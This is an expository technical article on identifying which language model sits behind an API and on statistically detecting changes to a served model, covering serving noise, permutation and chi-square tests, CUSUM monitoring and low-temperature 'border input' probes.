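# Identifying a served language model and detecting changes to it

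## Two questions about a model behind an API

Most people who use a large language model send text to a provider's application programming interface (API), and the provider runs the model and returns its reply. The request names a model, but the user cannot inspect what produced the reply. Researchers have therefore built tests in which a tester sends chosen prompts and draws conclusions from the replies. Some of these tests are for identification, also called fingerprinting, which means deciding which model from a known set is answering. Others are for change detection, which means deciding whether the replies still follow the same distribution as they did earlier, or as those of a trusted reference copy, whatever the cause of a difference.

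Suppose a provider serves Qwen2.5-14B, a model anyone can download, at one address, or endpoint. The provider stores each of the model's roughly 14 billion learned numbers, its weights, in 16 bits. To save money, it switches to a copy with the weights rounded to 8 bits, a change called quantization, and keeps the endpoint's name. The answer to "is this Qwen2.5-14B?" may still be yes, but the answer to "is this what I tested last month?" is no, because the rounded weights give slightly different probabilities for the next word and will change some answers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, made this switch on their own server while a separate program sampled the endpoint every hour. The program received no notice of the switch but registered a change at its next sample, whereas a tool built to identify the model would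 have been right to report none.

### From prompt to token

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. When a request arrives, the server joins the user's text to a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider or an application developer wrote and that the user normally does not see. The model then computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. A higher logit marks a likelier next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it with the temperature $T$ as

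$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The server draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Temperature sets how much the random draw matters. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% and the second 27% at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.1$, the first has 99.995%. At $T = 0$, the formula would divide by zero, so servers take the top token. At a low temperature, the outcome is uncertain only when the top tokens are almost tied. With logits of 2.00 and 1.99, for example, the split is about 52 to 48 even at $T = 0.1$.

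A logprob is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a token at $T = 1$, before sampling. In the first example, the two logprobs are −0.31 and −1.31, whatever temperature the user sets.

The text that a user reads depends on much more than the weights. A provider can train the weights further on new data (fine-tuning), delete some of them (pruning) or quantize them. It can rewrite the system prompt, adjust the filters that screen for misuse, or change the sampling settings. It can also replace the inference software, move to other graphics processors (GPUs), or change how it routes requests among machines. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a hosted system as a configuration that the provider assembles from all these layers when a request arrives and updates on its own schedule, often without changing the public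 name.

Much of this is ordinary maintenance, as when providers respond to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) or install faster software. Chauvin and colleagues also mention less welcome possibilities, such as quantizing the model without notice or serving a lighter one at peak hours. Even a setting that sounds minor can affect results. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 moved benchmark scores by as much as 10%.

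### Serving noise

Identical requests usually return different logprobs even when the provider changes nothing. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in 2025, the logprob of each candidate token fluctuated around an average. This variation, called serving noise, comes from hardware, software and batching rather than from a change to the model.

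The noise starts with rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a script that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals. Using fewer bits makes the problem worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a sum whose result depends on the order in a common 16-bit format but not in a 32-bit one.

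Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations, but it does not explain why that order would differ between two identical requests. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives results that agree to the last bit, and the computation that produces a token normally contains no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that, for language models, the differences do not come from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is the popular explanation.

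The set of other requests does vary. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on the load. Kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) also traces the noise to this mechanism. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be fully deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request is in. Users cannot see the other traffic, so the result looks random to them. Routing adds to the noise when it sends successive requests to different GPUs.

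Thinking Machines Lab measured how this affects text by giving Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The lab got 80 different answers, the most common of them 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Small shifts in the logits change the output only when the top two tokens are nearly tied, but once one token differs, the model generates the rest from different text. When the lab substituted kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels are slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions.

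*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies the noise in token probabilities because most of it doesn't show in the text. Because of this noise, two different answers to the same prompt don't prove that anything has changed. A change detector has to test whether the distribution of answers has shifted and stayed shifted. What counts as a change is still a matter of judgement. Chauvin and colleagues include any systematic difference, even one caused by new GPUs, because it can affect research and applications whatever its origin. But a provider that spreads its traffic over different kinds of machines produces variation all the time, and Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this can make it hard to tell a change from the normal behaviour of an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable.

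### Naming a model and noticing a change

Identification begins with a list of candidate models, and in closed-set identification the answer must be on that list. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) trained a closed-set classifier on 42 model versions, which would return one of those 42 even if the served model were a different version.

An open-set method can handle models it wasn't trained on. The open-set version of LLMmap converts an endpoint's replies into a list of numbers called a signature and finds the nearest signature in a database, so a tester can add a new model without retraining. Rejecting an unknown model is harder because it requires a threshold for how far a signature can be from the nearest stored one before the model counts as unknown. Richardeau and colleagues allow "Unseen" as an answer and conclude from their results that the open-set problem remains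 unsolved.

Identification also depends on what counts as the same model. Much identification work treats a quantized, fine-tuned or re-prompted copy as the original, because the goal is to recognise a developer's property even when it has been altered. Richardeau and colleagues instead identify an "instance", meaning an exact combination of weights, system prompt and sampling settings. Under that definition, the 8-bit Qwen is a separate entry in the database, and identification depends on details that other methods are designed to ignore.

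Detecting a change requires only a reference to compare with, not a list of candidate models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The tester collects answers from the reference distribution $P$ and the endpoint's distribution $Q$, then tests the hypothesis that $P = Q$. The reference may be the same endpoint at an earlier date or a downloaded copy of the model that the tester trusts.

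When a test compares an endpoint with itself at an earlier date, a pass doesn't show that the endpoint serves the right model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of companies that relay requests to other providers' models, notes that one such method detects departures from a baseline without establishing which model the baseline was. An endpoint that has served the same wrong model since the first day would pass.

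Both tasks differ from checking for a watermark, which an owner plants in a model to prove ownership of a copy later. According to *AdaptPrint* (2026), fingerprints typically come from traits a model already has, while watermarks come from deliberate modification.

### Access and scoring

A black-box tester sees only text, a grey-box tester also sees some logprobs, and a white-box tester has the weights. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 (23%) returned logprobs, between 5 and 20 for each token. A one-token reply with logprobs gives the tester up to 20 precise numbers, whereas a tester who sees only the token has to estimate its probability by repeating the query many times.

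Most change tests compute a score for how different the two samples are and report a change when the score passes a threshold. A test's false alarm rate is how often it reports a change when there is none, and its power is how often it detects a real change. Lowering the threshold raises both. Power also depends on the size of the change: a test may detect nearly every swap to an unrelated model but miss most light fine-tuning. If the probability of one token moves from 50% to 55%, a black-box tester who counts that token needs, by the usual formula, roughly 1,600 answers from before the change and 1,600 from after it to have 80% power with a 5% false alarm rate.

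A 5% false-alarm rate is common for a single experiment but far too high for continuous monitoring. An hourly test would average more than one false alarm a day even if the endpoint never changed.

Studies that compare detectors often report the ROC AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one (ties count half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It does not measure performance at the one threshold an operator must choose. Identification studies more often report accuracy, the share of endpoints that the method names correctly. Accuracy depends heavily on how many models are on the candidate list and how similar they are.

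### Who needs which answer

Security testers mostly want to know which model an application uses. Pasquini and colleagues compare identifying the model to the first stage of a conventional security test, in which the tester works out which operating system a remote machine runs. An attacker who knows that an application uses a particular downloadable model can refine hostile prompts on a copy of it without querying the application. Every application gives its model its own system prompt, so the identification method has to work across different system prompts.

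A buyer who suspects substitution may need to answer either question. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits shadow APIs, indirect services that resell access to models, to check whether they serve the models they claim. If a reseller is selling a cheap model under an expensive model's name, identification should reveal it. If the model has only been quantized, the name is still arguably correct, so the buyer needs to compare the served model with the original. Gao and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints deviated from the weights Meta had released.

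The model's name is little help to a researcher who repeats a study. If the system has stayed the same, a failed replication means that the first result was wrong or that the methods differed. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that with an unstable endpoint, the system may also have changed, and the researcher can't tell which explanation applies.

An auditor has a similar problem, with more at stake. A certificate issued in March is useful in June only if people are still using the system it covers. Conventional software has version numbers and cryptographic hashes to confirm this. A hosted model has a name and, in OpenAI's case, sometimes a system_fingerprint field, which Ristea and Mavroudis judge too unstable for this purpose. Richardeau and colleagues give the example of an "abliterated" model, whose weights someone has edited to disable its refusals. A method designed to recognise a model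 despite alterations will tend to give the original model's name. That is what the method is meant to do, but it could lead the auditor to apply the original's safety findings to a model that lacks its safety behaviour.

Ristea and Mavroudis build their account on this gap, separating discrimination between models from drift within a single named model. Methods for telling models apart pool many observations to average out the variation within each model, which is where drift would show. They write that a method calibrated to tell GPT-5.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.7 may not detect that an endpoint with a dated GPT-4o name has moved to a new configuration. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It says that fingerprinting typically works within a closed set and often tries to be robust to small variations, whereas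 change detection should react to "any change, however small".

The two papers nevertheless classify the equality test of Gao and colleagues differently. Ristea and Mavroudis list it under discrimination between models, while Chauvin and colleagues treat it as a change detector and use it as a baseline for their own. Gao and colleagues allow both uses, depending on where the reference sample comes from. In their earlier paper on logprobs, Chauvin and colleagues also note that a method for one task can often be converted into a method for the other. The more fundamental difference between the tasks is what the tester treats as noise. A tester who wants to identify the model tries to average out the effect of a new system prompt, while one who wants to know whether last month's results still hold needs to detect it.

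## Theory: choosing among known models and testing for equality

Identification and change detection can use the same prompts and replies, but they differ in the conclusions the tester can draw and the errors the tester tries to limit.

### Choosing the best match

In closed-set identification, if the tester knows how probable each reply is under each listed model, the natural choice is the model that makes the observed replies most probable:

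$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v} \sum_i \log P_v(y_i \mid q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, $y_i$ is the reply to it, and arg max gives the model $v$ with the largest sum. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use this kind of rule to name the model behind a reseller's endpoint. Their questions have a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. They ask each question many times to estimate every model's probabilities by counting replies.

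Counting fails for longer replies, which rarely repeat word for word, and the tester usually doesn't know the system prompt either. Pasquini and colleagues write a reply as a random draw from $s(LLM_v(q))$. The symbol $s$ stands for the prompting configuration: the system prompt, the sampling settings and any surrounding framework, such as one that adds retrieved documents to the prompt. The tester wants to learn $v$ and has no interest in $s$, which leads to two requirements for a query. Replies should differ as much as possible between models:

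$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{v,v' \in L}\left[d\big(LLM_v(q),\, LLM_{v'}(q)\big)\right]$$

They should also differ as little as possible when one model runs under different configurations:

$$q^* = \arg\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \in S}\left[d\big(s(LLM_v(q)),\, s'(LLM_v(q))\big)\right]$$

In these formulas, $d$ is a distance between replies, $L$ is the set of models, $S$ is the set of configurations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs.

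Ideally, a query's answers differ between models but stay steady when one model's configuration changes. "What's your name?" separates some models, but a system prompt that renames the chatbot changes the answer. Each model answers consistently when asked for the capital of France, but nearly all of them give the same answer. Pasquini and colleagues found that queries that are weak on their own can still help in combination, because some give a strong signal only for certain models or configurations.

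LLMmap's classifier also learns to ignore $s$. Its training data include each model under many configurations, always with the same label. For the open-set version, training moves the signatures of one model under two configurations closer together and those of different models further apart.

### Testing whether two distributions are equal

A change detector starts from the hypothesis that the reference distribution $P$ and the endpoint's distribution $Q$ are the same, and rejects it if the replies differ too much from what would be expected if it were true. The tester fixes the false alarm rate, $\alpha$, in advance and looks for the test with the most power. Rejection is evidence of a difference, but failure to reject may only mean that the sample was too small or that the difference appears only on prompts that were not tested.

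One common measure of how far apart two distributions are is the total variation distance:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The total variation distance ($TV$) between two distributions of replies is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no reply in common. For any test that uses a single reply, the false alarm rate and the rate of missed changes add up to at least $1 - TV$.

A distance calculated from samples is hard to interpret by itself, since two samples from the same distribution also differ. A permutation test uses the data to work out how large a distance chance alone would produce:

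1. Collect $N$ replies from the reference and $N$ from the endpoint, and calculate the distance $S$ between the two samples.
2. Put all $2N$ replies in one pool, ignoring where each came from.
3. Split the pool at random into two groups of $N$ and calculate the distance between them.
4. Repeat the random split $B$ times, for example 1,000.
5. Take the share of random splits whose distance is at least $S$. This share is the p-value, and the tester reports a change if it is below $\alpha$.

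If $P = Q$, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary, so the real split should look like a random one. Suppose an endpoint answered "yes" four times out of four last month, but "yes" once and "no" three times today. The total variation distance is 0.75, but 10 of the 70 ways to split these eight answers into two groups of four give that distance, so the p-value is 14%. With twice as many answers in the same proportions, only 90 of 12,870 splits give a distance that large, and the p-value falls to 0.7%.

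The procedure works with any distance, and the choice affects the test's power but not its false alarm rate. In their logprob paper, Chauvin and colleagues average each token's logprob within each sample and use the mean absolute difference between the averages. Gao and colleagues also describe an alternative that draws many fresh pairs of samples from the reference and records the distances between them. This can give more power, but it requires many samples from the reference, which are easier to get from a downloaded model than from last month's version of an endpoint.

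An auditor usually asks a model several questions. Miao and colleagues test each question separately and merge the p-values with the Cauchy combination test, whose result depends mostly on the smallest p-values. One p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 combine to about 0.005, so the merged test can still detect a difference that appears on only one question.

### A question with three answers

Suppose a one-word question has three possible answers. Model A, its variant A′ and an unrelated model B give them with these probabilities:

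| Answer | A | A′ | B | log(A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.50 | −1.61 |

The distance from A to A′ is half the sum of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, or 0.06. The distance from A′ to B is half the sum of 0.44, 0.06 and 0.38, or 0.44.

Now suppose the endpoint serves A′ but the tester's list contains only A and B. The tester adds up the last-column numbers for all the answers, then picks A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. Each answer from A′ adds 0.51 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.05. After 20 answers, the total averages 10.2, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The exact probability of choosing B is then 1.8%, so the tester almost always misidentifies A′ as its parent, A.

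Noticing that A has become A′ takes far more. The standard tool for comparing counts in categories is the chi-square test, and with $n$ answers from each side its power depends on

$$n \sum_y \frac{(P(y)-Q(y))^2}{P(y)+Q(y)}$$

With three categories and a 5% false alarm rate, this quantity must reach about 9.63 for 80% power. For A and A′ the sum is 0.00814, so the tester needs about 1,180 answers from each. With 20 answers from each, the power would be about 6%, barely above the false alarm rate. Two samples of 20 answers from an unchanged A differ by about 0.14 on average, more than twice the true distance between A and A′.

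Most of the gap between 20 and 1,180 answers comes from how much the models differ. By the same formula, a chi-square test needs only about 17 answers a side to detect a switch from A to B. If the list contained both A and A′, a tester would need about 1,100 answers to choose between them with a 1.8% error rate. Identification therefore takes few answers only when the candidates are far apart. An equality test needs fewer answers from the endpoint when the stored reference is very large, and about 560 are enough if the tester knows A's probabilities exactly.

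A dishonest reseller can make a substitute harder to detect through mixed routing, which sends a fraction $\pi$ of requests to the substitute and the rest to the advertised model. The endpoint's distance from the advertised model is then $\pi$ times the substitute's. An endpoint that serves B for one request in ten and A for the others gives the three answers with probabilities 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14. This distribution is only 0.05 from A's, and a chi-square test needs about 1,100 answers from each to detect the difference. A classifier that must choose one model will choose A. Miao and colleagues estimate $\pi$ by fitting mixtures of known models to the replies, but they assume that the reseller picks the diverted requests at random. A reseller who recognises test questions could send them to the advertised model, and the estimate would miss the substitution.

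### Why invariance leads to blindness

A classifier with only the labels A and B cannot report a change, however much data it has. With 1,180 answers from A′, the equality test has a good chance of detecting the change, but the classifier will almost always choose A. Both results are correct, because A′ differs from A but resembles it far more than it resembles B.

The usual remedy is a rejection threshold, but it has to be loose enough to accept A under system prompts and settings that the tool should ignore. If these change A's distribution by up to 0.10, the threshold must be at least 0.10, and A′, at a distance of 0.06, will pass no matter how many answers the tester collects.

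In practice, even a threshold for detecting entirely unknown models is hard to set. Pasquini and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest stored signature varied so much from model to model that no single cut-off was reliable. They replaced the cut-off with a second classifier that uses six summary statistics of the distances to all stored signatures, such as the mean, minimum and variance. On ten models outside the training data, its predictions of whether the database contained the model were correct 82.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

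Collecting more answers does not help if the tester measures a feature that discards the relevant information. Suppose the first answer in the example is the right one and the tester records only whether each reply is right. If A's probabilities change from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), the distance is 0.10, larger than the distance from A to A′, but the accuracy stays at 70%. No test that uses accuracy alone can detect the change, because its input has the same distribution before and after. Similarly, an identification tool cannot detect a new system prompt to the extent that its signature is the same under every system prompt.

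Change detectors can also miss differences between models. Gao and colleagues prove this for their preferred test, which compares replies position by position. For example, one model might say "red car" half the time and "blue boat" half the time, while another says "red boat" and "blue car" equally often. The two never give the same reply, so their total variation distance is 1. But both start with "red" half the time and end with "car" half the time, so the position-by-position distance is zero.

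Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because tests that can detect every difference need too much data. A model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens can produce so many different 50-token replies that a small sample may contain no duplicates, and a test that counts exact matches then has nothing to compare. Any practical test of long replies has to simplify them. A change detector should do this in a way that is unlikely to hide real changes, while an identification tool deliberately ignores some of them, such as a new system prompt.

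The distance between a variant's signature and the original model's is also a poor measure of how much the change matters. Pasquini and colleagues compared the signatures of five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with that of the original. The closest was an abliterated version, which no longer refuses harmful requests but answers most other prompts as before. The farthest was a medical model, partly because it named OpenAI as its developer. A test that flags only variants beyond a set distance would therefore be most likely to miss the abliterated version.

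### Testing every hour

The calculations so far are for a single test. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so at a 5% level it produces on average about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint that never changes. If the tests are independent, the alarms will be scattered over the year. Tests that reuse one stored reference sample are not independent, so although the average over many endpoints is still about 438, an unrepresentative sample can cause false alarms week after week on one endpoint while another has hardly any.

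Dividing the 5% by 8,760 would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%. Each hourly test would then use a significance level of about 0.0000057. In the three-answer example, this raises the number of answers needed each hour from about 1,180 per side to about 3,900 per side. A permutation test would need more than 175,000 random splits to produce a p-value that small.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured false alarms from repeated testing in a related setting, where companies use one language model to grade another's output and watch for changes in the grader. A common practice is to test a rolling window of recent scores at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on data in which nothing had changed.

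Li's alternative is an anytime-valid test, which keeps its false alarm guarantee however often the tester looks. It works like a bet that something has changed. In the three-answer example, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets that A has become A′. The tester multiplies the stake by 0.64/0.70, or about 0.914, whenever the endpoint gives the first answer, and by 1.2 whenever it gives either of the others. If the endpoint still serves A, the average multiplier is 0.70 × 0.914 + 0.30 × 1.2 = 1, so the bet has no expected gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to 5%. If the endpoint serves A′ from the start, the stake tends to grow and reaches 20 after somewhat fewer than 400 answers on average. That figure is optimistic because it assumes that the tester knows A exactly and has guessed A′. Li's version has to learn how to bet from earlier observations.

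This simple bet reacts slowly to a late change. After 1,000 answers from an unchanged A, the stake has typically shrunk to about 0.0003, and it has to recover that loss before it can raise an alarm. Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, avoid this. In the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, the tester adds up the logarithms of the same multipliers but never lets the total fall below zero:

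$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{P_{A'}(y_t)}{P_A(y_t)}\right)$$

The alarm sounds when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $b$. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring in these general terms, with a higher threshold reducing false alarms but delaying detection. In the example, a threshold of 9.1 guarantees an average of at least 8,900 answers before a false alarm, and the chart takes roughly 1,000 answers to detect a change to A′. At one answer an hour, the average time before a false alarm is about a year or more, and detecting the change takes about six weeks.

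A CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, so the tester can only limit how often this happens. Setting the threshold also requires knowing how the unchanged system behaves. Li calibrated a close relative of CUSUM, the Page–Hinkley detector, on separate data without changes. It stayed within its false alarm limit but detected one real change, to a more lenient grader, only 8% of the time.

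### How much difference to tolerate

With enough data, a test of exact equality will detect differences that nobody cares about. If a different server load moves the probability of one answer from 70% to 69%, a tester with about 33,000 answers from each period has an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% level. Serving noise also undermines the permutation test's assumption that the labels are interchangeable when nothing has changed. If all the reference replies come from a busy afternoon and all the new ones from a quiet night, the two groups also differ in server load, and the test may report a change when the provider has done nothing. Testing for "any change" is therefore workable only after the tester has decided which differences to count as normal.

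One way to do this is to list the acceptable distributions. When Gao and colleagues audited commercial endpoints, they accepted Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. They tested each endpoint against both versions and reported a deviation only if both tests rejected equality. This keeps the false alarm rate at its chosen level for either version but reduces the test's power. A tester could also set a maximum distance, or tolerance. A′ counts as A at a tolerance of 0.10 but as a change at 0.05, although proving that change would take a very large sample because A′ is only slightly over the limit.

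For hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues judge each endpoint against its own past behaviour. They compare the latest 24 hourly samples with the previous 24 and report a change only if the distance between them is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeds a fixed minimum. This rule is far stricter than a 5% test. It keeps noisy endpoints from setting off constant alarms but can miss modest changes on them. They mention CUSUM as an alternative that others could try.

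Configuration is harder to handle, because whether it counts as noise depends on what the tester wants to detect. Miao and colleagues found that overriding the requested settings could make their test reject an endpoint that still served the right model, and that the effect varied widely between models.

The tolerance also has to suit the prompts. In their later paper, Chauvin and colleagues treat a total variation distance of 0.5 as a change. On the three-answer question, a test with that threshold would miss A′ and only just detect a complete switch from A to B. The threshold works for them because they use border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are practically tied as the most probable first token, so even a tiny change in the model can shift the distribution a lot.

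## Theory: why some prompts react to tiny changes

In the three-answer example, a tester needed more than a thousand answers from each side to notice that A had become A′, because the change only slightly altered how often the model gave each answer. A tester who can choose the question can manage with far fewer. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues work out which prompts react most to a small change in a model's weights. They conclude that the tester should look for border inputs, which are prompts whose most likely first tokens are tied, and send them at the lowest temperature the endpoint allows. They call this method Black-Box Border Input Tracking, or B3IT.

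### Signal and noise in a single token

The analysis covers only the first token of the reply. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\mathbf{p}_0$ the probabilities of the possible first tokens for some prompt. A provider's change moves the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a direction $h$, from $\theta$ to $\theta + \varepsilon h$. The direction specifies which weights rise, which fall and in what proportion.

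With one weight and one probability, the new probability would be roughly the old one plus $\varepsilon$ times a derivative. With billions of weights and many tokens, the derivatives fill a table called the Jacobian, $J$, which has a row for each token and a column for each weight. The new probabilities are then

$$\mathbf{p}_1 \approx \mathbf{p}_0 + \varepsilon J h$$

The signal is $Jh$, the rate at which the probabilities move. The tester sees only $n$ sampled tokens, though, and the share of answers that consist of a given token varies by chance around its probability $p$, with variance $p(1-p)/n$. Chauvin and colleagues combine signal and noise in one ratio:

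$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = h^T J^T F^{-1} J h$$

Here $F$ contains the variances and covariances for a single answer. The calculation leaves out one token because the probabilities must add up to 1. If only two tokens are possible, the ratio is the square of the rate at which $p$ changes, divided by $p(1-p)$.

This number determines how well any test can do. For a false alarm rate $\alpha$, the best possible test misses the change with a probability that approaches

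$$\Phi\left(Q_\alpha - \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\;\mathrm{SNR}(h)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $Q_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, about 1.645 for 5%. The best test has 80% power when $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{SNR}(h)$ reaches about 2.49. A change half as large takes four times as many answers, and doubling the SNR cuts the number to a quarter. The best test knows both distributions exactly, so a real tester will need more.

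### The effect of temperature

The tester can't see the weights or choose $h$, but can choose the prompt and usually the temperature, written $\tau$ here. For a language model, the ratio becomes

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\, h^T J_z^T\, \Sigma(\mathbf{p}^{(\tau)})\, J_z h$$

The matrix $J_z$ is the Jacobian of the logits, so $J_z h$ lists how fast each token's logit moves. The matrix $\Sigma(\mathbf{p}) = \mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^T$ makes everything to the right of $1/\tau^2$ the variance of these rates over tokens drawn from the model's distribution at temperature $\tau$. This variance is zero if the change raises every logit equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and close to zero if one token has nearly all the probability.

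The factor $1/\tau^2$ comes from the softmax function, which divides the logits by the temperature. A logit shift of 0.01 at temperature 0.1 has the same effect as a shift of 0.1 at temperature 1.

Lowering the temperature therefore magnifies every logit shift, but it also concentrates the probability on the top tokens, which can shrink the variance. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the outcome as $\tau$ approaches zero depends on whether there is a tie:

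- If one token has the highest logit, $\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)$ falls to zero.
- If two or more tokens share the highest logit, $\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)$ grows without limit for almost every direction $h$.

They call this a phase transition. When one token leads by $\Delta$, lowering the temperature $\tau$ shrinks the probability of the others like $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, much faster than $1/\tau^2$ grows. In a tie, the probability stays divided among the top tokens, so the variance settles at a fixed positive value while $1/\tau^2$ keeps growing. The only exceptions are changes that move all the tied logits at the same rate. A randomly drawn direction of change has zero probability of being an exception, because each token has its own weights in the model's last layer.

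Two prompts, each with two possible tokens, show the size of the effect. In the first, the tokens have equal logits, and in the second, one token's logit is 0.1 higher. The change adds 0.01 to the logit of one token in the first prompt and of the lower token in the second. The table gives that token's probability before and after the change, and the number of answers the best test needs for 80% power with a 5% false alarm rate.

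| Temperature | Tied tokens | Answers needed | Lead of 0.1 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.5025 | about 250,000 | 0.4750 → 0.4775 | about 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.5250 | about 2,500 | 0.2689 → 0.2891 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 → 0.7311 | about 30 | 0.00005 → 0.00012 | more than 70,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 → 0.99995 | 5 | practically 0 → practically 0 | more than 10³⁹ |

At a temperature of 1, the tied tokens end up with probabilities of 0.5025 and 0.4975, and the change is very hard to detect with either prompt. At 0.001, the probabilities are about 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the model almost always picks the same token. The prompt with a lead of 0.1 works best at a temperature of about 0.04, but detecting the change still takes about 1,200 answers. At lower temperatures, that prompt soon becomes useless.

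### Where ties come from

In exact arithmetic, the probability that two logits are equal is zero, so border inputs should not exist. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they observe to limited numerical precision and serving noise.

Many models compute their logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant bits. Between 16 and 32, its numbers are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 19.98 both round to 20. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, found that the top two logits were exactly equal at 1.5% of 18,689 token positions in answers by the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Near-ties are more common. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the top two probabilities are often very close in reasoning models.

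At temperature zero, the server takes the top token, and answers vary because serving noise can reverse the order of the top two. An exact tie alone is normally not enough, because the same software will pick the same token each time the calculation gives the same two equal values. When Khan and Kumar R decoded prompts in batches of four instead of one at a time, 69% of 150 answers changed within 128 tokens. Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed none of the 60 answers they checked. Across this and two other ways of running the model, no answer first diverged where the top token led by more than 0.375, and 39% of the divergences began at exact ties.

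Border inputs at temperature zero therefore depend on how the provider does its arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the top tokens of Qwen2.5-0.5B when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token differed at 320 of 32,640 positions in bfloat16, at 45 in float16 (also a 16-bit format, but with finer steps), and at none in a 32-bit format. A provider could remove this source of variation by using Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels. A tester would then have to use a temperature just above zero, where the server still chooses at random between exactly tied tokens.

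Finding border inputs takes only trial and error. B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one first token. If two tokens are equally likely, three tries reveal both 75% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that three tries per prompt require the fewest requests unless more than three quarters of prompts are border inputs. If 1% are, finding each one takes about 399 requests with three tries per prompt, 400 with two and 456 with four. They found at least one border input on most of the commercial endpoints they searched.

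Rounding also limits the sensitivity predicted by the theorem. A stored logit can't move by 0.01 if the nearest available values are 0.125 away. If the unrounded value is equally likely to be anywhere between two available values, a shift of 0.01 changes the stored value only about 8% of the time, but then by the full 0.125. So a very small change may break some ties completely and leave others unchanged.

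### Comparing which tokens appear

For the test, Chauvin and colleagues use a simple model of a border input at temperature zero, in which each of the $k$ tied tokens appears with probability $1/k$ and no other token appears. The set of tokens that can appear is called the support. A small change usually breaks the tie and reduces the support to one token.

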